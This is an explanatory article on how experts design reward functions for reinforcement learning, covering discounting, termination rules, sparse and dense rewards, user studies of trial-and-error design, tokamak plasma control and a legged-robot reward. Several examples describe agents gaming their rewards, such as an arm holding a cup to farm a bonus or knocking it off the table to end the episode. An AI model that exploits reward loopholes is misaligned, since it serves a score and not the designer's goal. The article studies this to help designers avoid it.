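# How experts design reward functions for reinforcement learning, and why robots make it hard

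## What does an expert decide when writing a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, without being shown the correct actions. After the program acts, it receives a number, called the reward, from a rule called the reward function. A learning algorithm then changes the program's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Researchers have trained programs this way to play chess, Go and poker, to run the cooling in data centres and to control robots. For many tasks, especially robot tasks, a person has to write the reward function, and the algorithm increases the total reward whether or not a higher total reflects what the person wanted.

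### The learning loop

A robot arm might have to take a cup from a table and put it on a shelf. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook, describes such a task as a loop between an agent, which is the learning program, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. The environment includes the cup, the shelf, and even the arm's own motors and sensors. It also includes the reward calculation, because that calculation defines the task and the agent should not be able to alter it.

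At each time step, the agent receives the state, which for the cup task might be the angle and speed of every joint plus the positions of the cup and the shelf. It then chooses an action, such as a voltage for each motor. One step later, it receives a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. A trajectory is one recorded run of states and actions, from the arm's starting pose to the end of the attempt.

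What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, and usually later rewards count for less. If Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, the discounted return from step t onwards is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) ranges from 0, where only the next reward matters, to 1, where every reward counts in full. Setting γ to 1 is safe only when trajectories end, because an endless run of +1s adds up to infinity. Trajectories vary because motors slip and cups start in different places, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over many trajectories. Reinforcement learning is based on the assumption that maximising the expected sum of one number can capture everything people mean by a goal, which Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis.

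### Discounting, time steps and endings

The reward function is only part of what the designer decides. Suppose the arm earns +10 when the cup stands on the shelf, loses 4 if the cup hits the shelf hard, and earns 0 on all other steps. The arm acts ten times a second, and the trajectory ends when the cup is in place. In a quick run, the arm places the cup on step 20, after two seconds, but the cup hits the shelf hard, so the net reward is 6. In a careful run, the arm places the cup gently on step 60, after six seconds, and earns the full 10.

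With γ = 0.99, the quick run has a return of 6 × 0.99¹⁹, about 4.96, and the careful run has a higher return of 10 × 0.99⁵⁹, about 5.53. With γ = 0.95, the quick run's return is higher by a wide margin.

| Discount factor and time step | Return of the quick run | Return of the careful run |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (no discounting), 100 ms | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| γ = 0.99, 100 ms | 4.96 | 5.53 |
| γ = 0.95, 100 ms | 2.26 | 0.48 |
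| γ = 0.99, 50 ms | 4.05 | 3.02 |

The switch comes at a discount factor of about 0.987. People tend to overlook the last row. It has the same rewards, discount factor and arm movements as the second row, but the controller acts twenty times a second. Each run therefore takes twice as many steps, so the discount applies twice as often and the banging run has the higher discounted return.

The computer scientist Brad Knox recommends judging the combined effect of step length and γ by working out how many seconds pass before a reward shrinks to a tenth of its value. With 100-millisecond steps, as Knox calculates in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, that takes 22.9 seconds at γ = 0.99 and 2.19 seconds at γ = 0.9. If a robot needs six seconds to place a cup, the reward for placing it still counts substantially at the start of the task when γ = 0.99, but counts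 for almost nothing when γ = 0.9.

Knox would leave discounting out of the definition of any task that ends. People do not discount outcomes exponentially when they judge them, and an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. Many learning algorithms apply a discount factor, usually 0.99 or lower, to keep learning stable, but Knox treats that as a setting of the algorithm, separate from the task definition.

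But dropping the discount can remove the agent's reason to finish quickly. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement. Every run that ends in an escape has a return of exactly 1, whether it took a minute or an hour. A common fix is to give a reward of −1 per step until the robot exits. The undiscounted return is then minus the number of steps taken, so maximising it means escaping in as few steps as possible.

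That repair makes the termination condition, the rule that ends a trajectory, very important. Suppose the cup-carrying arm receives −1 per step and the trajectory also ends if the cup falls to the floor, which seems natural because the attempt is over. A careful placement on step 60 now has a return of −60, while knocking the cup off the table on step 5 has a return of −5, so knocking it off is the better policy. With a reward of +1 for success and 0 otherwise, the same termination rule would do no harm. As Knox points out, subtracting a constant from every reward is harmless only when all possible trajectories have the same length.

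Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, prevented this by letting a trajectory end only at the goal. If the robot runs out of time, it moves to a new starting pose and the step count continues, with an added penalty for the time the reset takes. At −1 per step, with a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a robot that times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps gets a return of −385.

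The time step affects how easily the agent learns as well as what it learns. Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, trained an industrial arm to bring its fingertip to a target, with the negative of the distance as the reward. Compared with a baseline of one action every 40 milliseconds, the arm learned worse at 8 milliseconds, better at 80, and worse at 160. Very short steps make consecutive observations almost identical, while very long ones make control coarse and slow down data collection. The team kept the discount factor at 0.995 per step, so longer steps also meant that rewards were discounted over more seconds, and we can't separate the two effects from these results.

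A complete statement of the problem therefore includes at least the reward function, termination conditions, discount factor and time step. Published work often leaves some of these out. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined ten papers on self-driving in detail and found that only one reported all four thoroughly. They had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

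### Stating the goal and helping the learner find it

Sutton and Barto say a reward signal should both frame the designer's goal and assess progress towards it. These requirements conflict when the task is to put a cup on a shelf.

The goal is easy to state. The task metric, the measure of performance that people care about, might be the share of attempts that end with the cup upright on the shelf, perhaps with a limit on time and breakages. The closest reward function gives +1 when the cup stands on the shelf with the gripper clear of it, and 0 at every other step. This is a sparse reward. Its average undiscounted return is the success rate, so the algorithm maximises the task metric itself.

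The first +1 is hard to get because an untrained policy moves the joints more or less at random. By luck alone, it must reach the cup, close the gripper around it, lift it, carry it over the shelf and let go at the right height. Suppose random motion completes each of those five stages one time in twenty, which is generous. Then one attempt in 3.2 million succeeds, and at ten seconds an attempt, the arm would run continuously for about a year before its first reward. Until then every trajectory has a return of 0. An attempt that nearly grasps the cup scores the same as one that never gets near it, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring one policy to another. According to Sutton and Barto, Marvin Minsky described this as a "plateau problem" in 1961.

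A dense reward gives the agent feedback at nearly every step. For the cup, the designer might add the distance from gripper to cup and the distance from cup to shelf, and use the negative of the sum as the reward. A small movement in the right direction then increases the reward immediately. But the agent is now trained to maximise something other than the task metric. An arm that presses the cup against the underside of the shelf holds it a few centimetres from the target spot, so it gets close to the maximum reward at every step while its success rate stays at zero.

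Vasan and colleagues measured this trade on a simpler task, a simulated two-joint arm that must bring its fingertip to a target and stay there. They specified it in three ways:

- a dense version, with the negative distance to the target as the reward and +1 for each step inside it;
- a sparse version, with +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere;
- a minimum-time version, with −1 per step until the fingertip came to rest in the target.

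All three versions used the same learning algorithm and settings, with 30 training runs each. The dense and sparse versions ran for a fixed 1,000 steps. The minimum-time version, whose reward never varies, is no more informative than the sparse one.

The dense reward gave the fastest learning, as most practitioners would expect, but the minimum-time version produced better finished policies. They reached the target about three times as fast on the easy variant and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed on it longer. On the hard variant, they also earned more of the dense reward than the policies trained on it. The rule for ending an episode may partly explain these results. Only the minimum-time version required the arm to nearly stop, which helps it stay on the target, and the other policies struggled to do this. On two real arms, the minimum-time advantage was marginal.

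These results depend on how often an untrained policy reaches the goal by chance. Vasan and colleagues settled on a rough threshold of ten hits in 20,000 steps, and all four of their real robots learned to reach targets from camera images with one to four and a half hours of experience, not counting resets. The time limit per attempt also affected the number of hits. One arm averaged about 13 with a limit of three or six seconds and fewer than 8 with a limit of thirty, presumably because an arm stuck in a useless position stays there until the reset. The cup task falls far short of the threshold, so it needs more than a bare success reward. At ten steps a second, 20,000 steps allow 200 ten-second attempts, so ten hits would require a chance success rate of one in twenty. The guess above was one in 3.2 million.

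### The textbook advice

The two best-known textbooks in the field agree that designers should not use the reward to show the robot how to do its task. Sutton and Barto write that the reward should specify the result the robot is to reach, not how to reach it. A chess program, for example, should get a reward only for winning, because a program that also earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They would put the designer's knowledge of how to reach the result into the initial policy, or into the initial value function, which is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from each state.

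*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, makes the same point with a vacuum cleaner. If the designer scores the vacuum by how much dirt it picks up in a shift, its best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Giving the vacuum a point for each clean square at each time step removes that incentive. Knox and colleagues summarize the advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

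The advice does not rule out dense rewards, since the vacuum cleaner's better reward is dense. Sutton and Barto themselves suggest a small penalty for jerky motion at every step of a pick-and-place task, alongside +1 for each object placed. Whether that penalty counts as rewarding an outcome depends on why the designer included it. If jerks spill the coffee or wear out the gears, smoothness is part of what people want, and it is reasonable to lose some speed for it. A bonus for gripping the cup by its handle does not reward an outcome if nobody cares how the cup got there, and an arm could keep collecting it by repeatedly gripping and releasing the handle.

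Sutton and Barto also qualify their own rule. Later in the book, they describe experiments in which an agent with limited time, information or computing power came closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a somewhat different one. They compare this to how evolution made animals find certain tastes rewarding because they cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods. A designer faces a similar problem when a robot will never find the shelf by chance. Theorists have worked out conditions under which adding extra rewards to guide the robot leaves the best policy unchanged.

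In practice, designers often depart from the advice without checking these conditions. Knox observes that most reinforcement learning problems have a single reward function that mixes the goal with the hints, and that engineers usually arrive at it by trial and error. Once the two are mixed, nobody can tell from a high return alone whether the cup is on the shelf.

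## How do experts arrive at a reward function in practice?

Most experts write a first version of the reward function, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, and revise the reward until the behaviour looks right. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares ways of automating this process, mentions the process's nickname, "graduate student descent". The name is a pun on gradient descent, the standard method of improving a neural network in small steps.

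### The loop

The first version is usually a weighted sum, meaning several reward terms with a weight on each. For the arm that puts a cup on a shelf, a designer might start with

reward = −1 × (distance from gripper to cup) + 0.5 × (1 if the arm is holding the cup) + 10 × (1 if the cup is on the shelf)

and end the trajectory at success or after 100 steps. The designer trains a policy, perhaps overnight, then watches videos of it and plots its return and its success rate. Suppose the return has climbed while the success rate has stayed at zero, and the videos show the arm holding the cup in the air.

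Holding the cup earns more reward than putting it on the shelf. An arm that grasps the cup at step 20 and holds it until the end, at step 100, collects 80 × 0.5 = 40 after the grasp. With the same grasp, an arm that puts the cup on the shelf at step 60 collects only 40 × 0.5 + 10 = 30. So the designer raises the weight on success from 10 to 30 and trains again. Placing the cup at step 60 now earns 50, but holding it until the last moment and then placing it earns 70, and the new videos show the arm doing this. In the third round, the designer gives the holding bonus only once per trajectory.

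Almost all experts seem to refine their reward functions by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two universities and the AI research divisions of two large companies. All of them had designed a reward function in the previous year, and half had designed their most recent one for a robot. Twenty-two of the 24 had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. So had all eight teams of driving researchers who answered the same question from Knox and colleagues.

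The practitioners could choose more than one answer about how they worked. Fifteen had started from intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 had borrowed someone else's reward function, and only 10 had started from a performance objective for the task. Eighteen judged the result by watching the trained agent, and 15 by plotting a performance metric. Only two scored example trajectories, although that check needs no training and would have exposed both of the cup designer's mistakes.

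Seven of the practitioners had revised the reward to close a loophole that the agent was exploiting, and 13 had revised it because performance had levelled off too low. Eleven had responded to that second problem by changing the learning algorithm or its settings. Practitioners therefore often adjust both the reward and the algorithm, each to suit the other.

### Thirty people and a simple task

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 participants work for an hour each on Hungry Thirsty, a simulated task on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but it works only if the agent is at the food and not thirsty. Drinking relieves thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% per step. A trajectory lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

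A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants chose these numbers, a learning algorithm from three options, and settings such as the discount factor. They could then watch the agent, plot the task metric and try again. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

The participants could have used the task metric itself, 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, as the reward, because all three algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of them shaped their rewards. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each.

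To check the final choices, Booth and colleagues computed the best possible policy under each participant's reward and discount factor, so the results did not depend on how well an algorithm learned. They then compared that policy's score on the task metric with the best achievable score. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had written a reward that would lead even a perfect learner to do the wrong thing in some layouts.

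### Forgetting that rewards add up

Participant P23 assigned a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These values rank the states sensibly, but they let an agent collect 0.5 at every step by standing at the water and drinking, hungry but not thirsty. To do what P23 wanted, the agent has to walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, and walk back to the water.

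Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so suppose it always takes ten. If the food is 3 steps away, as in the easiest layout, the agent earns 0.5 on each of 3 steps out, 1 on each of 7 steps of eating, and −0.05 on each of 3 steps back, for a total of 8.35 over 13 steps. If the food is 9 steps away, as in the hardest layout, the agent eats for only one step, and the total is 5.05 over 19 steps.

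| Average reward per step | Staying at the water | Cycling, food 3 steps away | Cycling, food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| P23's reward | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Task metric as the reward | 0 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

In the hardest layout, the best policy under P23's reward is to stay at the water and never eat. That policy scores zero on the task metric, so cycling scores higher at either distance.

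These figures leave out discounting, the step spent drinking and the 200-step limit, and they are calculated as if thirst came at regular intervals rather than at random. If thirst comes at random and the agent turns back as soon as it is thirsty, cycling earns about 0.62 and 0.39 per step. Staying at the water earns between 0.45 and 0.5, depending on whether constant drinking prevents thirst entirely, so the conclusion still holds.

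Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and 83% of them set their reward values by ranking how good each state was. The researchers consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Participant P25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. The best policy under the resulting reward was to drink forever. A learning algorithm adds the rewards up, so a mildly good state that the agent can stay in can be worth more than an excellent one that takes effort to reach.

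Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating. One of them, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward with that feature. Luck in testing may have played a part, because each training run placed the food and water at random, and about one person in five would not see them in opposite corners in four runs.

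### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Even a reward that encodes the task correctly may work well only with the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats another reward in the designer's own setup but does worse than that reward across the whole range of algorithms, settings and environments that people might use. The term comes from statistics, where an overfit model matches the data it was built on but predicts new data badly.

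To measure how common this is, they gave each of the four Hungry Thirsty numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded combinations that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They then trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. An agent's score was the number of steps it spent without hunger throughout training. They then changed one setting, retrained all the agents, and compared the two rankings of the reward functions.

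They also compared four algorithms: Q-learning and the three from the study (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The study's three use neural networks and train much more slowly, so this comparison covered only 107 rewards, all written by the study's participants and valid in the easy layouts.

| What changed between the two rankings | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
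| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and 0 when they agree on half. At 0.07, a reward that beats another with a discount factor of 0.99 has about a 53% or 54% chance of also beating it at 0.8, barely better than a coin toss.

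The same reward function could perform very differently at different discount factors. One gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Across 1,000 further training runs at each setting, it produced about 13,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8.

The near-zero correlations need some care to interpret. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did for the arm that banged the cup down, so with some of these rewards the agent may have faced a different problem at each setting. That doesn't explain the result for the learning rate, which affects only how the agent learns. But noise also pulls rank correlations towards zero, and each score in the large comparison averaged only ten runs.

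The retests in the paper's appendix also suggest that plain rewards transfer to other settings better than the correlations imply. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was not. This is the task metric, rescaled and shifted by a constant, and the shift doesn't change which behavior is best because every trajectory lasts 200 steps. In runs of 1,000 agents, this reward did about as well as the supposedly best reward at 0.5 and clearly better than the supposedly best one at 0.8. It lost at the higher learning rate, by about 54,000 steps to 77,000. Among the 107 rewards from participants, the unaltered task metric came first with both PPO and A2C.

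Overfitting matters most when researchers compare algorithms. Suppose a team spends a month adjusting a reward while training with its own new algorithm, then trains an older algorithm on the finished reward and reports that the new one performs better. The month of adjustment favoured the new algorithm, so the team can't tell from the comparison which is better. The same problem affects ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of an algorithm to see whether performance drops. Performance may drop only because they tuned the reward to the complete version. The problem is worse when researchers also use the tuned reward to measure success, which Booth and colleagues point out is common.

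Some experts recommend defining the reward twice. One version defines the problem and stays the same for every algorithm, while the other is a setting that users may tune for each algorithm. Knox's lecture treats the discount factor in much the same way.

Participants also seemed to overfit, though the evidence for this is weaker. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the three algorithms. P20, for instance, discarded a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger with DDQN and submitted one that gave about 1,000.

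But "clearly better" meant a gap of 20,000 steps out of a possible million. The test also used standard settings instead of the participants' own, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited one setup from a poor reward. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 11 of 24, or 46%.

### Were these really experts?

The participants were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and 1 postdoctoral researcher. People could qualify by having passed a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth. They had an hour with an unfamiliar task. The first 12 worked on a larger grid, which the researchers shrank after seeing people struggle. On the larger grid, 4 of 12 reward functions were valid in every layout, and on the smaller one, 10 of 18 were.

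The 53% figure therefore describes mostly students working quickly on one gridworld. Professionals with weeks to work might do better, but they usually face more reward terms and slower training, and often have no exact task metric to plot. The survey drew on people closer to the profession, but it covered only 24 of them and relied on their own accounts of what they did.

Two newer studies recruited more experienced people, though only 11 each. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave practitioners the easier task of choosing the better of two finished reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw the reward functions and a ranked set of example trajectories. They chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. The researchers deliberately included rewards that ranked states by how good they looked,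 which made the choices harder than a random sample would have been.

Accuracy rose to 93% when participants also saw a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone who knows the task ranks some trajectories, and the score measures how closely the returns under a given reward function reproduce that ranking. Calculating it requires no training runs, and it draws attention to whole trajectories, which the Hungry Thirsty participants had tended to forget.

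Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then asked 11 people with advanced degrees who use reinforcement learning in academic or professional work to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Six of them saw the coefficient as they worked and five did not. Those who saw it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others. Agents trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other group. With groups this small, the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points each, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Nobody trained an agent while choosing weights, so the 20% doesn't measure how well the ordinary loop works.

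*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a process in which the designer works out the fundamental objectives, finds measurable outcomes that capture them, and selects some of those outcomes as reward terms. The weights then come from asking a person which trajectories they prefer, rather than being set by hand.

Sometimes the exact weights matter little. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested rewards for simulated human arm movements, such as reaching for a target. With no penalty for effort, changing the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. When the reward did penalize effort, weighting that penalty too heavily made the agent fail the task. I suspect that weights generally matter most when the agent can increase one term of the reward by neglecting another,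 as it can by drinking instead of eating, but the evidence comes from a few tasks.

### Designing a reward with physicists

In real applications, the experts on the task and the experts on reinforcement learning are often different people. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the very hot gas, or plasma, needed for nuclear fusion. The team trained a policy in a simulator to set the voltages of the Swiss machine's 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, then ran it on the machine without further training.

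The reward began with physical targets, such as the plasma's current, its position and the outline of its boundary. The team converted the simulated error for each target to a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores with formulas that give lower scores more weight. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, a plain average gives 0.5, but one such formula at a typical setting gives about 0.11. The agent therefore gains little from perfecting the current while the shape is wrong. A trajectory that broke an operating limit ended with a large penalty.

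Other parts of the reward depended on knowledge of the equipment and the simulator, which expertise in reinforcement learning alone would not have provided. The coils' power supplies could get stuck at zero when a current changed direction, so the team discouraged currents near zero, and the policy learned to use higher voltages to get past zero. The simulator was unreliable in some conditions, so the team used rewards and termination conditions to keep the agent away from them.

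Beyond that, the team tried to specify as little as possible. To hold two separate plasmas in the machine at once, they rewarded the agent for keeping both in position while their currents rose, and left it free to choose their shapes. The policy held them for the full 200 milliseconds of the experiment. Each round of trial and error generally took one to three days of training, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

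Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, followed up by changing how strict the reward was. Two numbers set the score for each target. An error at or below "good" scores 1, and an error equal to "bad" scores 0.1. For an error x, the formula is

score = 2 / (1 + 19ᵘ), where u = (x − good) / (bad − good), with a maximum of 1.

The original reward set "good" at 0.5 cm and "bad" at 5 cm, assuming the published values are in metres. The stricter version used 0 and 2.5 cm.

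| Error | Score under the original reward | Score under the stricter reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

Under the original reward, the agent gains nothing by reducing an error below 0.5 cm. The stricter reward keeps increasing as the error shrinks below that point, but it is almost flat far from the target, so an agent that starts there gets little guidance.

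Both effects showed up in simulation. When the agent only had to hold a plasma in its starting shape, the stricter reward cut the average shape error from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. The team then tried a harder task, called a snowflake, in which the agent must form two special points in the magnetic field and bring them close together. Agents trained on the stricter reward from the start mostly failed. Training on the original reward first and then switching to the stricter one worked, and brought the error in the points' location down to 0.29 cm. The same amount of extra training on the original reward only brought it down to 0.54 cm.

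A designer would struggle to predict this from the formula alone, and Tracey and colleagues remark that "reward function design is an art". They had also tried tightening the reward gradually on the easier task, but found no significant improvement.

Results on the real machine were mixed. In the snowflake experiment, the location error was about half that of the 2022 controller, 1.74 cm against 3.66 cm, but the team had also improved other parts of the training. The plasma also became unstable and collapsed after 0.58 seconds. On the easier task, the policy trained on the stricter reward had half the shape error of its closest rival in simulation but a larger error on the real machine, 0.86 cm against 0.70 cm. Each policy was tested in only one experiment on the machine. The team suspects that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range covered in training, and concluded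 that reducing the simulation error further would help little on this task.

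## What does a hand-written robot reward look like, term by term?

Papers on walking robots often print the whole reward function in a table. *CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives one for the Lite3, a four-legged robot that weighs about 11 kg. Their paper is about a new input to the policy, and they used the same reward for every method they compared, so they had little reason to make the reward unusual.

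The robot has to follow a velocity command, which consists of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. Fifty times a second, the policy chooses a target angle for each of the 12 joints. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of 14 terms. Two score how closely the robot follows the command, eleven are penalties, and one, for foot air time, can be positive or negative.

### The tracking formula

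Both tracking terms use the formula

score = exp(−error²/σ)

where the error is the difference between the commanded and the actual velocity. The score is 1 when the error is zero and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows, and σ (sigma) sets how fast it shrinks. The usual value is 0.25. Chen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *SLR*, use it in a very similar reward, and it is the default in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, the settings page of a software framework for training legged robots.

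| Actual speed when the command is 1 m/s | Score, σ = 0.05 | Score, σ = 0.25 | Score, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 m/s | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.007 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 0 (standing still) | 0.000000002 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Choosing σ, like choosing how strict to make the tokamak reward, means trading off precision near the target against guidance far from it. Even a σ of 0.25 gives little guidance for fast commands. If the command is 2 m/s, standing still scores about 0.0000001 and creeping forward at 0.1 m/s scores about 0.0000005.

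A designer could instead use the negative of the squared error, which doesn't flatten out when the error is large. But a robot that tracked badly could then increase its total reward by falling over, like the arm that knocked its cup off the table. The exponential score is always positive, so each extra step on its feet adds to the robot's reward, and no single error can reduce the reward for a step by more than the term's weight.

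### One time step, added up

Suppose the command is 1 m/s straight ahead, and the robot is mid-stride at 0.8 m/s with two feet on the ground. Here σ is 0.25, and the values in the fourth column below are plausible guesses for a robot of this size.

| Term | Formula | Weight | Value at this step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | exp(−error²/σ) | 1.0 | error of 0.2 m/s | +0.852 |
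| Turning rate | exp(−error²/σ) | 0.5 | error of 0.1 rad/s | +0.480 |
| Vertical speed | speed² | −2.0 | 0.1 m/s | −0.020 |
| Roll and pitch rate | rate² | −0.05 | 0.4 rad/s | −0.008 |
| Orientation | (sine of the tilt angle)² | −0.2 | 5° | −0.002 |
| Body height | (height − 0.36 m)² | −1.0 | 2 cm too low | −0.0004 |
| Torque | sum of squared joint torques | −0.00001 | 8 N·m at each joint | −0.008 |
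| Joint acceleration | sum of squared accelerations | −0.00000025 | 100 rad/s² at each joint | −0.030 |
| Action rate | sum of squared changes in the action | −0.01 | 0.3 for each joint | −0.011 |
| Collision | number of contacts with a force above 0.1 | −1.0 | none | 0 |
| Joint limits | total distance past the limits | −10.0 | none | 0 |
| Foot air time | seconds in the air − 0.5, for each foot that lands | 1.0 | no foot lands | 0 |
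| Standstill | distance of certain joints from their default angles | −0.05 | not standing | 0 |
| Foot slip | summed speed of the feet on the ground | −0.05 | two feet at 0.05 m/s | −0.005 |
| Total | | | | about 1.25 |

The standstill term's name suggests that it applies only when the command is to stand, but the formula in Yang and colleagues' paper has no such condition.

The two tracking terms add 1.33, and all the penalties together subtract 0.08. Speeding up from 0.8 to 0.9 m/s would add 0.11, which is more than the robot could gain by avoiding every penalty.

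The penalties are small only because this robot already walks well. Most of them grow with the square of the motion. If an untrained policy thrashes the legs at 600 rad/s² instead of 100, the joint acceleration penalty alone is 1.08. Other penalties are rare but large, such as 1 for knocking one knee against a step and 0.5 for pushing a joint 0.05 radians (about 3°) past its limit.

Foot air time also counts only when a foot lands, and it is a penalty if the swing was shorter than half a second. In a trot, two feet land together. If each has been in the air for 0.3 seconds, the term is 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4 on that time step, or about −0.03 per time step when spread over the whole stride.

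That discourages the first attempts at walking. A robot that stands still under this command earns about 0.52 per step, nearly all of it for not turning. If it starts to trot at 0.1 m/s with quick 0.2-second swings, its tracking score rises by 0.02, but the air-time term subtracts an average of 0.06 per step. The extra tracking reward doesn't make up for the air-time penalty until the robot reaches about 0.2 m/s. Robots trained on rewards like this do learn to walk, but the penalties make it harder.

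Software often replaces a negative total reward with zero, as LeggedGym-Ex does by default. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) describes the same rule for Cassie, a two-legged robot, as a way to keep large penalties from destabilising training. But while the original total stays below zero, a robot that thrashes a little less than before still gets zero, so the reward doesn't reflect the improvement.

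As LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* explains, frameworks of this kind may also multiply every weight by the length of the time step, so that the weights act as rates per second. With steps of 0.02 seconds, the total above becomes 0.025, and perfect tracking earns 0.03. The averages in *CARO* fit this scale, with the four methods earning between 0.0128 and 0.0145 per step across 25 combinations of terrain and payload.

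RMA, an older method, earned the highest reward per step but succeeded less often than Yang and colleagues' own method. They counted a trial as a success if the robot covered 10 metres in 15 seconds without falling. RMA earned 0.0145 per step and succeeded in about 82% of trials, while their method earned 0.0143 and succeeded in about 87%. The reward has no term for falling, so a robot that falls loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards.

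### Where the weights come from

Yang and colleagues probably inherited most of these numbers. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a nine-term walking reward, and many groups, including Yang's, have built on its code. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) list nine such weights for ANYmal, a much heavier four-legged robot. Eight of them match the Lite3's, and the ninth, for foot air time, is 0.125 instead of 1.0.

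Inherited weights can suit one robot better than another. Sabatini and colleagues' table for the A1, which is about the size of the Lite3, has a torque weight 20 times as large. With that weight, the torque penalty in the worked step would be 0.15 instead of 0.008, making it the largest penalty. Neither paper shows which value is better.

### What each term is for

The 14 terms serve four purposes. Some measure outcomes that people care about, and others are shaping terms, which guide learning without measuring those outcomes. As a rough test, a term measures an outcome if someone would complain about a finished robot that did badly on that term and well on everything else.

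| Purpose | Terms | Outcome or shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | speed, turning rate | outcome |
| Physical safety | collision, joint limits, torque | outcome, though torque only partly |
| Transfer to hardware | action rate, joint acceleration, vertical speed, roll and pitch rate, orientation, foot slip | mostly shaping |
| Style | foot air time, body height, standstill | shaping, unless people care how the robot looks |

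Walking is unusual in that the goal itself gives a dense reward. The simulator supplies the robot's exact speed at every step, so the designer does not need to add separate rewards for getting closer to the commanded speed.

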